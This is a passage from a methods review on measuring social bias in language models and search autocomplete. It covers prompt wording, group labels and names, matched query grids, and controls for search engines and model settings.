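These results probably exaggerate the problem for newer models. Even with worked examples, seven of the 12 models chose the right answer only 32% to 36% of the time when the scene contained a clue, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. A model that can't do the task may react to small changes in format because little else determines its answers. The range between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow as researchers add formats, so a range from nine formats isn't comparable with a range from three.

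Instructions meant to reduce bias didn't always work. Hida and colleagues tried 12, including reminders not to rely on stereotypes. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average score of 9.15 without such an instruction, and between 8.66 and 12.61 with one.

#### Asking about one group or two

Template audits usually name one group per query, but a researcher can also name two groups and make the model choose between them. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on existing benchmarks. In a simplified example, a school is looking for a maths teacher, and the model is asked either whether the school should hire Mary or which of Mary and James it should hire.

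The parity gap is the difference between how often a model favours one option and how often it favours the other. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. One benchmark pairs a sentence that fits a gender stereotype with one that reverses it. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.77 when it had to choose between the sentences, but a gap of only about 0.06 in absolute value when it judged each one separately. An audit that asks about one group at a time could therefore find almost no gap in a model that shows a large one when forced to choose.

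The two designs gave similar results when the text contained enough information to determine the right answer. The large gaps appeared when there was no right answer, as is usual for a query such as "Should older women…". The gaps sometimes favoured the group with less social power. Many models preferred women in a benchmark that offers people an advantage, and mostly attributed toxic statements to men in another.

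Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested some of the models and benchmarks with 54 versions of each prompt, combining three wordings each of the opening, the answer instructions and the closing line with two orders for the parts. The gaps varied less across the 54 versions when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. This was especially clear when the model had to choose between two options.

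But the same instruction also made the preferences stronger. When it was removed, GPT-OSS-120B's gap fell from 0.77 to 0.00, although the version without reasoning also ended with "My answer would be:", so the prompts differed in more than one line. A model can prefer the same group under every wording, so consistent results across wordings don't necessarily indicate fairness.

#### Refusals that change more than the ratings

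Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, compared places instead of social groups. They tested decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The models rated places around the world on topics such as the average intelligence of residents. The researchers then correlated the ratings with infant mortality, which they used as a sign of poor living conditions. A negative correlation means the model tended to give lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality.

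They repeated the test on 500 places with four altered versions of the prompt. Two were rewordings, for example "How smart the people who live here are" instead of "Average Intelligence of Residents". The other two changed the rating scale. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on intelligence, with each place identified either by its coordinates or by its name:

| Version | Refused, coordinates | Correlation, coordinates | Refused, names | Correlation, names |
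|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | −0.48 | 12% | −0.62 |
| Reworded introduction | 4% | −0.41 | 21% | −0.42 |
| Reworded topic | 0% | −0.58 | 8% | −0.60 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 17% | −0.21 | 17% | −0.31 |
| Reversed scale | 61% | −0.49 | 36% | −0.01 |

Refusals rose from 10% to 61% when Wongso and colleagues reversed the scale so that 0 meant the highest level. They count this as a meaning-preserving change, but it changes how the model has to answer, not just the wording. The two plain rewordings had smaller effects. The new introduction lowered refusals when the prompt gave coordinates and raised them when it gave names, so it didn't make the model more or less cautious in general.

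The correlation was negative in nine of the ten results and close to zero in the other, so the direction of the bias was fairly stable, but its size varied. Some of that variation may come from refusals, since the correlation includes only the places that the model rated. With the reversed scale and coordinates, the model rated about 195 of the 500 places.

One model's sensitivity to wording is evidently a poor predictor of another's. The second model, Jev-1.14, never refused to rate residents' intelligence, and its correlations hardly changed across wordings, ranging from −0.76 to −0.72 with coordinates and from −0.90 to −0.83 with names.

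#### An asymmetry that mostly held

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov also found a pattern that largely held when the wording changed. They asked models to choose between two actions in everyday moral dilemmas, first without any information about who was involved. They then gave the gender and race of the person affected, either as a plain label or as the solution to a logic puzzle, and counted how often the choice changed in that person's favour or against them.

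Replacing the label with a puzzle raised the rate of changes against the person by 4.4 percentage points, averaged across models and groups. The rate of changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Shafiei and colleagues argue that models behave more fairly when an explicit label makes the question look like a fairness test.

They tried three other wordings on six models and 20 dilemmas to check that this didn't depend on the original wording, "Assume that individual X is the person described as". Changes against the person were more common than changes in their favour in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording. This supports a slightly weaker claim than the main one, because the published figures for the new wordings only compare the two rates and don't show how much each rose when a puzzle replaced the label.

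The net result for a single model could still reverse. The table shows the rate of changes in the person's favour minus the rate of changes against them, in percentage points:

| Model | "Suppose for a moment" | "If individual X turns out to be" | "Imagine you have learned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −14.5 | −10.7 | −17.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −7.4 | −24.8 | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −29.7 | +13.4 | −5.3 |
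| Grok 4.1 | −12.1 | −9.1 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29.7 | −22.4 | −26.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −30.7 | −36.4 | −29.2 |

Four of the six models had negative results with every wording, while the results for Gemini and Gemma changed sign between wordings. With only 20 dilemmas, a few answers can change a result a lot, and Shafiei and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the same wording. The table is decent evidence of a general tendency across models, but weak evidence of how any one model treats people.

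### Rankings of models

A company choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their exact scores. In *BiAxisBias*, small changes of wording mostly did not change the ranking. Gan and colleagues ranked the eight models by how many stereotypes they agreed with across all five questions, then compared that ranking with the one for each question. For each of four questions, at most one of the 28 pairs of models was in a different order. For the fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", four pairs were in a different order.

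GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score with every wording. The models in the middle changed rank most, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranking from third to sixth. The comparison slightly overstates stability, because the overall ranking includes the answers to the question being checked.

Changing the wording can shift scores by up to 14 points but barely change the models' ranking if it moves most models in the same direction, or if the models were far apart to begin with. The hypothetical models A and B switched places partly because their gaps were similar with the first wording.

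#### When the task changes

Changing the task had a larger effect. Gan and colleagues converted the same 200 statements into four kinds of test, each modelled on an existing benchmark. In one, the model chose the more natural of two sentences, and in another it answered a question about a short scene. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, the two models' ranking reversed at least once between tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the stereotyped answer 14.75 percentage points less often than LLaMA-3 70B when answering questions about scenes, but 14.07 points more often when choosing between sentences.

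Some of the nine reversals involved models with nearly equal scores, but for five of the pairs the evidence was strong in both directions. The researchers checked 200 of the 800 converted items by hand and found serious faults in 17. Removing those 17 items did not eliminate any of the reversals.

Part of the reason may be that a model can pick a stereotyped sentence as the more familiar and natural one while rejecting the stereotype. In about 31% of responses, the choice matched the stereotype but the model's written explanation didn't endorse it. The reverse happened in only 3%. A forced choice can therefore make a model look more prejudiced than its explanation does.

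The answer format can also change how models rank on bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small open models 360 BBQ questions about gender. The models answered by multiple choice, by rating their agreement with a statement, or in their own words. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with multiple choice and the least biased when answering in its own words.

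A single model can give inconsistent answers when the format of a question changes. In one scene, a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard, while a girl finds the class too easy. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" in multiple choice but answered "The boy" in its own words. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths.

Merzlyakova and colleagues suggest that scores were low for different reasons in different formats. With ratings, strong answers for and against a stereotype can cancel out, so a model that gives many extreme ratings may still average close to zero. When models replied in their own words, they more often avoided giving an answer. The researchers used another language model to sort these replies, and it may have marked some real answers as undecided, so the free-text results could understate the bias.

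*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten standard audit tools on ten frontier models. As with the four tasks in *BiAxisBias*, the tools detected bias but ranked the models differently. The tools differ in much more than wording, so this isn't evidence that a minor rewording would change the rankings.

Using more templates makes both scores and rankings more reliable, even when the total number of responses stays the same. Gan and colleagues simulated this with 360 templates that varied the task, the tone, the role given to the model and the source of the opinion, as well as the wording. They compared the simulated audits with each model's average score across all 360 templates. Audits that put 200 statements into one template were off by 10.63 points on average and ranked 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order. Audits that used 200 random combinations of template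 and statement were off by 1.86 points and misordered 4.8% of pairs. The improvement would presumably be smaller for templates that differ only in wording.

### Questions, statements and verbs

Very few published tests isolate the choices that matter most in a search-style query set. None of the experiments above compares "Are older women…" with "Older women are…", or "can" with "should". The five equivalent wordings in *BiAxisBias* are all questions.

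The closest test of a verb is Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of "is", "was" and "can be described as". They found that even a verb's tense can have a large effect, but they tested an old model that was filling in a hidden word. Selvam and colleagues also changed verbs, but their verbs describe an event in a scene, such as buying a bagel, and don't determine what a query asks about a group.

The closest comparison for sentence form is between Nakanishi and colleagues' Japanese statements and the "why" questions made from them. The questions drew harsher completions, but they also added a presupposition, and the models may have reacted to that rather than to the question form. The result also covers completions in general, so it doesn't show whether the gap between any two groups grew.

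A researcher could isolate the effect of sentence form by comparing completions of "Are older women…" and "Older women are…", then doing the same for older men. This would show whether the form changes the completions for each group and the gap between the two groups. Running each query several times would show how much the completions vary even when the wording stays the same.

The same design works for "can" and "should", but a difference between the results would mean something else. "Is this a statement you agree with?" and "Do you agree with this statement?" ask for the same judgement, so a large difference between the answers suggests that the measurement is unreliable. "Can older women…" and "Should older women…" ask different things, so both results can be correct even if a gap between women and men appears only after "should".

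## Changing the name of the group

An auditor can also keep the template fixed and change the group's name. "Gay people" and "homosexuals" refer to roughly the same people, as do "Black people" and "Blacks". If a system completes the same question differently for two such names, some of the measured difference between groups may come from the names the auditor chose.

### Labels that trigger refusals

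The search-style questions that Leidinger and Rogers put to seven language models included ten labels for sexual orientation. Several models consistently refused questions about "gay people", "gay men" and "gay women". The labels with the fewest refusals were "asexual people", "bisexual people", "pansexual people" and "queer people". If the topic of sexual minorities in general had triggered the refusals, the rates would have been similar for all of these labels, so the trigger seems to have been the word "gay". Perhaps the models' safety training included many examples with that word and few with the others, but the developers have published too little about the training to check.

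These models would have appeared cautious in an audit that used "gay people" to represent sexual minorities, but they would have answered much more often if the audit had used "bisexual people" instead.

A label that models rarely refuse can still get unfavourable completions. In the same study, completions about asexual people were especially negative in tone. DisinfoLab, which counted any stereotype as negative, classed 90% of Google's 40 suggestions about asexual people as negative, a far higher share than for any other sexual orientation. Filters may cover less familiar words less thoroughly.

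### Grammar, tone and added detail

People infer more from a noun ("a homosexual") than from an adjective, but there is little evidence on whether models do the same. Leidinger and Rogers's list has four pairs suitable for testing this: "Asians" and "Asian people", "Blacks" and "Black people", "Hispanics" and "Hispanic people", and "Whites" and "White people". Their published results combine the two labels in each pair. Separating them would help only a little, since each label has only twelve questions.

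Labels also differ in tone, and the tone can change over time. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) measured how far 30 years of *New York Times* text showed people acting and deciding for themselves, which it called agency. "Gay" appeared in contexts with significantly more agency than "homosexual", and agency fell about twice as fast for "homosexual". *Evolving Label Usage within Generation Z when Self-Describing Sexual Orientation* (2022) found that "homosexual" had lost more importance among younger people than any other label it examined. The advocacy group GLAAD advises writers to avoid the word. A model could therefore complete "Homosexuals are…" less favourably than "Gay people are…" because different people write the two phrases, in different kinds of text.

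Informal labels can also add new associations. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) lists the words that a stereotype dataset links to various groups. Both "mother" and "mommy" are linked to "caring", "loving", "nurturing" and "overbearing", but only "mother" is linked to "strong" and "housekeeper", and only "mommy" to "sexy" and "childish". Most of the differing words occur only once, so the lists can illustrate the problem but not measure its size.

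The effect of singular and plural labels is harder to isolate, because the template often determines which one fits. "I love…" takes a plural such as "deaf women", while "Hi, I'm…" takes a singular. To test the difference, an auditor needs a template that accepts both, and even then the verb has to change, as in "Why does a deaf woman…" and "Why do deaf women…".

A gap in refusal rates between "women" and "men" doesn't predict the gap between "Black women" and "Black men". Leidinger and Rogers found that models generally refused questions about female groups more often than those about male groups, but the pattern often reversed when the label also named an ethnicity. Qwen1.5 refused more questions about Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men than about women from the same groups, and four other models refused more questions about Black men than about Black women.

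In search, a longer group label may get no suggestions. DisinfoLab reports that Google completed "can women" but not "can black women". For this reason, DisinfoLab left combined identities out of its comparison with GPT-3.

Some labels, such as "lesbians", specify gender without a separate word for it. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out that stereotypes about gay men and lesbians concern both gender and sexual orientation. A difference between the results for "lesbians" and "straight people" could therefore come from either.

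### Word lists that stand for a group

Researchers often represent a group by a list of words, called seeds, instead of a single label. They use seeds mostly with word embeddings, which turn each word into a series of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. A researcher can then measure how close the words for women are to unpleasant words.

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 well-known papers. It took six of the lists for women and measured how close each was to unpleasant words in two sets of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. The six lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. As a result, some lists showed little difference between the two genres, while others showed a large one.

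The lists were not interchangeable. One began "sister, female, woman, girl, daughter" and another began "lady, nun, heroine, actress, businesswoman". A third consisted of roles such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", so it measured attitudes to stereotypically female roles as much as attitudes to women.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a pair of lists separates two groups. Their coherence score runs from 0 to 1, and a low score means that the model can hardly tell the lists apart:

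| First list | Second list | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| sister, mother, aunt, grandmother… | brother, father, uncle, grandfather… | 0.909 |
| countrywoman, sororal, witches… | countryman, fraternal, wizards… | 0.375 |
| Black surnames: Harris, Robinson, Howard… | White surnames: Harris, Nelson, Robinson… | 0.050 |

The first two rows are both meant to compare women with men. In the last row, Harris and Robinson are on both lists, so a finding of "no racial bias" with these surnames would mean very little. Yet seven of the 18 papers reused seeds from earlier bias research, and Antoniak and Mimno warn that researchers often reuse seeds without rechecking them.

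#### Hundreds of descriptors

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) tried to cover many more ways of naming people. Its dataset, HolisticBias, combines 594 descriptors, such as "Deaf" and "Catholic", with nouns such as "grandmother" and 26 templates to produce 459,758 sentences. More than two dozen people, including members of some of the groups described, helped choose the descriptors. The nouns matter as well, since some of the 30 nouns imply a gender and others avoid it (*Multilingual Holistic Bias*, 2023).

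Smith and colleagues measured the likelihood GPT-2 assigned to each sentence. For the template "I love [group]", they compared every pair of descriptors within a category. The likelihoods differed significantly for 75% of pairs of ability descriptors and 38% of pairs of nationalities.

These percentages may reflect more than prejudice. The ability descriptor "able-bodied" was among the most likely and "non-disabled" among the least likely, though both describe people without disabilities. A more favourable view of one group therefore can't explain the difference. Word length can't explain it either, because the comparison used only descriptors with the same number of tokens. The most likely reason is that "able-bodied" is more common in GPT-2's training text.

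Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference between descriptors, harmful or harmless, so the result fits their definition. An auditor looking for prejudice could use such synonyms as a check. If the results for two names of one group differ as much as the results for two different groups, the measure may reflect the choice of name more than the group.

The label's effect also depends on the template. Likelihoods varied much more between descriptors after "I love", "I like" or "I hate" than in neutral sentences such as "Hi, I'm…".

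### Personal names in place of labels

Some audits use personal names such as Jamal or Emily instead of group labels and let the reader or model infer the group. The method comes from experiments in which researchers send employers matching job applications under different names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models by having them rate texts that contained different names. Eighteen models rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident.

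These results are remarkably consistent across models, but a name can suggest more than race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used birth records from New York state to show how unevenly names indicate race and how much they vary by class:

| Name | Children with Black mothers | Mothers with at least some college education |
|---|---|---|
| DaQuan | 91.8% | 12.8% |
| Jabari | 92.1% | 56.8% |

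Swapping DaQuan for Jabari would barely change the racial signal in the records but would greatly change the class signal. Other names that researchers have used for Black applicants are weaker signals of race. The share of children with Black mothers was 84% for Latoya, 80% for Jamal, 61% for Leroy and 56% for Keisha.

An experiment that signals race through names depends on how people interpret those names. In a survey of 7,881 people, Gaddis found that respondents were less likely to see a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, as Jalen and Nia are. Choosing middle-class names to remove the class difference can therefore weaken the racial signal too.

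Stating a person's education doesn't fully stop their name from signaling class. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 full names. Respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with less education and lower incomes. In one of the five studies, respondents were also told each person's degree, but they still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with white names. The gap was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities. Language models may link names to class in the same way, since they learn from human writing.

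#### Names and labels in newer models

Few studies of current models swap two labels for the same group, such as "Black" and "African American". More studies compare labels with names. The largest of these, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models for medical, legal and salary advice. The prompts indicated the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male".

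They then asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the prompt was meant to indicate a Black user:

| How the prompt indicated race | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

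Finding no gap when names are used to signal race could mean that the model treats Black and white users equally, or that it didn't connect most of the names with race.

The method of indicating race could also reverse the gap. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the gap favoured Black users under at least one method and white users under another, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single method would have found a different direction from the majority of methods in 32.4% of cases. The majority isn't necessarily right, but disagreement this common makes a result from one method hard to trust.

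Tonneau and colleagues used 23 explicit labels, including "Black", "Black American" and "African American", but treated them all as one method in their main results. The labels also described the user, whereas a query such as "Why are [group]…" is about other people. Their results are a strong reason to test labels in template audits, but don't show how large the effect would be there.

Naming a group outright can increase bias or reduce it. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), seven models tended to match words from Straattaal, a variety of Dutch, with personal names linked to a migration background. Bias rose when the prompt also stated the language varieties and the ethnic background of the names, and for larger models it came close to the maximum score. Shafiei and colleagues had found that explicit labels reduced bias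 in moral dilemmas, perhaps by making the question look like a fairness test. The difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results, since labels also make it easier to sort words by group in a matching task.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that using surnames to indicate a group showed promise for reducing stereotypes, but that models sometimes interpreted the surnames in unintended ways. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models given two names were between 2.49 and 22.08 times more likely to choose the first than the second, so an auditor has to run each pair in both orders. The age and gender that the chosen names suggested also varied with the sentence.

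### When a label brings in something else

#### A second meaning

Google often completed DisinfoLab's queries containing "Russian" with suggestions about Russian tortoises, a popular pet. Across race, ethnicity and nationality, 11.97% of Google's suggestions were incoherent or unrelated to the group. If an auditor counts these as neutral, the audit will understate how negative the suggestions are about a group whose name has another common meaning. Suppose 4 of 10 suggestions for "Russian" are negative ones about people and another 4 are about tortoises. The negative share is 40% of all suggestions but 67% of those about people.

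A longer label, such as "Russian people", should remove most of the results about tortoises. But it also changes the grammar, so the auditor has to compare it with "French people" rather than "the French". Adding "people" may not help when both meanings of a label refer to people. "Goths", which is on Leidinger and Rogers's list, could mean fans of a style of music or the ancient people who sacked Rome.

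#### Unequal frequency

When a label is rare, a search engine has fewer past queries containing it and a language model has fewer training examples. Smith and colleagues included invented words in HolisticBias to see how models handle terms missing from their training data, and GPT-2 assigned these words much lower probabilities than real descriptors. Some real terms caused similar problems. When a user said that "BIPOC moms" (Black, Indigenous and other mothers of colour) were the best, the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it didn't know the term.

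That reply is a failure for people who use the word, but it isn't evidence of hostility towards them. An auditor can check whether the word caused it by repeating the prompt with a more familiar label, such as "Black moms", although that label covers fewer people.

#### No equivalent in another language

Liu and colleagues had to change their list of groups when they compared Google with Baidu. They dropped "frat boys", "sorority girls" and "gingers", which have no direct Chinese equivalents. Chinese also has different words for paternal and maternal grandparents, and they used the paternal ones, which were more relevant to searches on Baidu. The Chinese query about grandfathers therefore leaves out maternal grandfathers, whom the English query includes.

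Baidu returned nothing for "boomers", "hipsters" or "blondes", and Liu and colleagues suggest that these groups are unfamiliar in China. The translation may also have contributed for "boomers", because the Chinese term the paper lists, *ying'er chao*, means "baby boom", which is an event and not a group of people. An empty result for "Why is the baby boom so…" is therefore weak evidence of how Baidu treats older people.

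A correct translation can also differ in tone. Their examples translate "men" as the everyday *nanren* but "women" as *funü*, a rather formal word common in official language, instead of the everyday *nüren*. An auditor who compared only *funü* with *nanren* would change the formality as well as the gender. Even spelling can matter, as the two Arabic spellings of "woman" did on Google Egypt.

### Are "Blacks" and "Black people" the same group?

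Researchers differ in whether they combine synonymous labels for a group. *RedditBias* (2021) puts "gays", "gay people" and "homosexuals" into a single target group, along with terms for lesbians, bisexuals and transgender people. The case for combining synonyms is that an audit is about how a system portrays people, and those people are the same whatever a user calls them. Averaging across labels also makes the result depend less on the oddities of any one word.

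The argument against averaging results across labels is that different people may use them. Someone who types "Why are Blacks…" may have different views from someone who types "Why are Black people…", and a system that has learned from both may reproduce the difference. On this view, the two wordings are separate questions, and their average doesn't describe any real user. Tonneau and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers report results separately for each way of indicating race and give the range.

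An invented example shows what an average can hide. The figures are the share of unfavourable completions:

| Type of label | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun ("Blacks", "Whites") | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Adjective ("Black people", "White people") | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Simple average | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The 5-point gap doesn't appear with either type of label. Weighting the labels by how often people use them would be more realistic, but it can distort the comparison just as mixing question words can. If the noun makes up 5% of references to Black people and 25% of references to white people, the weighted figures are 21% and 22.5%. The result is now worse for white people, though it isn't in either row of the table.

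Reporting the labels separately is the better default, because readers can average separate results but can't recover them from an average. The milder-sounding label can also elicit stereotypes. Leidinger and Rogers report that, without its chat template, the model Mistral completed questions about both "Blacks" and "Black people" with racist claims about intelligence or the brain.

### Matching labels across groups

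The first step is to give every group labels of the same grammatical type and level of detail. Gaps appear easily. For example, Leidinger and Rogers's list has "Asian mothers", "Hispanic mothers" and "White mothers" but no "Black mothers", and it has "guys" only for Black and white people. If an auditor averaged all the labels for each group, the Black average would include fathers but not mothers, so stereotypes about absent fathers would count for more. Eight kinds of label exist for all four groups: the plain noun, "people", "Americans", "men", "women", "parents", "fathers" and "kids". The comparison would be fairer if it used only these and left out "fathers", because "mothers" is missing.

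Matching grammar doesn't guarantee matching tone. "Asians" is an ordinary word, while many readers find "Blacks" disrespectful. Some groups have no good match at all:

| Label | Closest match | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| older women | older men | Little besides gender |
| Black people | White people | Writers often leave white people's race unstated |
| gay people | straight people | Writers seldom discuss straight people as a group |
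| lesbians | straight women | A single noun against a phrase |
| Muslims | Christians | How common each religion is where the text comes from |
| bisexual people | None | "Monosexual people" is rare and includes gay people |

*RedditBias* pairs "bisexual" with "monosexual", which means attracted to only one gender. This compares a familiar word with one that few people use, and "monosexual" covers both gay and straight people. *RedditBias* also pairs "lesbian" with "straight", which changes both gender and sexual orientation.

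When there is no matching group, the auditor can ask a narrower question. Comparing "bisexual people" with "gay people" shows whether a system treats the two minorities differently, and comparing "bisexual people" with "people" shows the effect of naming the group. The auditor can also compare how several systems complete the same query about bisexual people, which requires no second group.

Using at least two labels for each remaining group lets the auditor see whether a gap depends on the name. The auditor should count how often each label occurs in a large collection of text, and check a sample of completions for second meanings of the label before scoring them. A native speaker should check translated labels for meaning, tone and coverage. If "older women" does worse than "older men" but "elderly women" does no worse than "elderly men", the auditor should report the gap as specific to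 the first pair of labels.

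## Collecting comparable samples: query grids, repeated runs and missing answers

Once an auditor has matching labels, they run the same queries for each group under the same conditions. Even then, some queries will return nothing, and how the auditor counts them can determine which group looks worse.

### Building the grid

The auditor first combines every label with every template, so that each group gets the same wordings. Ha and colleagues used this kind of grid on YouTube, with 84 queries per racial group.

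A complete grid can still lose half its cells when a program runs it. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, describe how this happens with virtual agents, which are automated browsers that imitate a person searching. Their agents moved on to the next search engine and the next search term at the same time, so with two engines each agent sent every other term to the same engine. The same thing would happen to an auditor who alternated between two groups while working through four templates:

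| Order | Group | Template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older women | Are [group]… |
| 2 | Older men | Can [group]… |
| 3 | Older women | Do [group]… |
| 4 | Older men | Should [group]… |

Four of the eight combinations are missing, and no template has results for both groups. Ulloa and colleagues recommend running a second machine in parallel, starting with the other engine. Here, the second machine would start with the other group.

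Each group also needs the same number of queries, since more queries usually return more stereotypes. Percentages correct for this, but they are less reliable for the group with fewer queries. DisinfoLab collected 144 completions about women from each system it tested, but only 67 about transgender and non-binary people, so one completion changes the second group's percentage more than twice as much.

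Auditors must then choose what to compare the results with. A second social group shows whether the system treats one group worse than another. A non-social control, such as an animal or an object, shows how negative the completions are when the template is not about people. The instructions for *suggests*, a software package published by Ronald Robertson (gitronald), include an example from May 2019, when Google completed "geese are" with "evil", "mean", "aggressive", "jerks", "the worst", "scary" and "annoying", along with three neutral suggestions. An auditor who found that 70% of the suggestions after "[Group] are…" were unfavourable would need to know that the share for geese was the same. Because geese have an unusually poor reputation, it is better to use several controls.

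The auditor should fix the list of queries before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to add templates that produce striking completions and drop the dull ones. Searching through many templates can mislead even an honest auditor. If two groups do not really differ, and each of 20 independent templates has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A small trial run is still useful for finding broken queries, as long as the auditor leaves its results out of the analysis.

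Auditors also need to choose the standard of comparison in advance. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) measured the share of women in Google's image results for national parliaments. For lower chambers, the average was 29.2%, far below half but slightly above women's actual 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The paper treated the two comparisons as separate hypotheses. An auditor who chose between them after seeing the results could report either that Google shows too few women or that it roughly matches reality.

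Finally, the auditor has to correct the grammar without introducing meaningful differences between the groups' queries. Writing "an Asian man" beside "a Black man" is harmless, but pairing "Why are Germans so…" with "Why are the French so…" adds "the" to only one query. The auditor can use "German people" and "French people" instead, or drop the template for both groups.

Comparable queries are harder to write in languages with grammatical gender, because words such as "politician" or "citizen" often have a masculine and a feminine form. Rohrbach and colleagues used the name of the parliament followed by the local word for "person", as in "senate person", because that word has little or no gendered meaning in most languages. Hardly anyone would type this query, but it is equally unusual in every country.

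### Controls for search engines

The user's account, search history, language and location have to be the same for every group. An auditor can log out and open a fresh browser for each query, and can also delete all stored browser data, as Ulloa and colleagues' agents did after every search.

Ulloa and colleagues started their searches at the same moment, with a new round every seven minutes, so that a change at the search engine would affect all browsers alike. Two identical browsers can still get different results, because search engines introduce some random variation, so they ran several machines under the same conditions to measure it. They collected search results, but the same precautions apply to autocomplete suggestions.

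Their records also show how a technical fault could be mistaken for bias. In October 2020, 99% of their Firefox agents collected text results from Google, but only 30% of their Chrome agents did, because Google detected the automated Chrome browsers more often. If an auditor had used Chrome for one group and Firefox for the other, the first group would have seemed to get far fewer results. Ulloa and colleagues recommend rotating the search engines among the machines so that a broken machine affects every engine equally. An auditor can rotate the groups among the machines in the same way.

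Search engines can also change a query without warning. In Ulloa and colleagues' collections, the search engine changed the Spanish word "protesta" ("protest") to "protestant" and dropped the Q from a Spanish search for LGBTQ rights. The auditor should save both the query the program sent and the one the search engine used.

#### Location

Auditors usually control location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. Rohrbach and colleagues used one to search from 56 countries in August 2023, with one agent in each. With only one agent per country, auditors can't tell whether an odd result reflects the country or chance.

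They therefore ran a second audit in March 2024, with 20 agents searching at the same time from each of 11 locations. Every agent searched for the same 20 parliamentary chambers, for a total of 11 × 20 × 20 = 4,400 queries. Women made up an average of 22.5% of the people shown for lower chambers, compared with 29.2% in the first audit. The figure for upper chambers barely changed (27.0% and 28.1%). The second audit covered fewer countries and fewer images per search, so the drop for lower chambers may be unrelated to the date. To isolate the effect of time, an auditor has to repeat the same queries from the same places.

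Location made less difference within one country. Ha and colleagues compared YouTube's suggestions in New Jersey with those in four other states and found that between 87% (Washington) and 97% (Texas) were the same. An auditor studying only the United States could probably sample fewer locations and more dates.

#### Date and repeated waves

How often to repeat the queries depends on how fast suggestions change. Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (2019), collected suggestions for the names of 629 German politicians twice a day. They compared Google's lists using a similarity score that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and gives more weight to the top of the list. Consecutive lists had an average similarity of 0.98. Average similarity to the first list fell to about 0.5 by July 2017, roughly five months after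 the start, and to about 0.45 after a year.

Some suggestions must last a long time while others come and go quickly, often with the news. If every suggestion had been equally likely to disappear, a loss of 2% every half-day would have left almost nothing after a year.

Waves a few days apart, like the three that Ha and colleagues ran, can reveal short-lived suggestions but not slower changes. Querying all the groups in each wave is also important. If an auditor collected suggestions about older women in January and older men in May, about half of the apparent difference between the groups could come from the difference in dates. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij built the dataset for *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* between January and May 2021, and warn that the same method may not give the same results later.

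They collected suggestions through the search engines' application programming interfaces (APIs), which send data directly to a program without a web page. This is simpler than controlling a browser, but Ulloa and colleagues cite evidence that APIs sometimes return different search results from the ordinary page. An auditor who wants to know what users see should compare a sample of API results with those shown in a browser.

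### Controls for language models

An auditor testing a language model has to record the exact version and the date, because a company can update a chatbot without changing its name. The system prompt and chat template need to stay the same, since changing either can alter both refusals and toxicity. Each query should go into a new conversation, with memory and web search turned off, so that an answer about one group can't influence the next. Running the queries in random order prevents an update partway through from affecting only one group.

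Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most likely next word. If the model gives word *i* the probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

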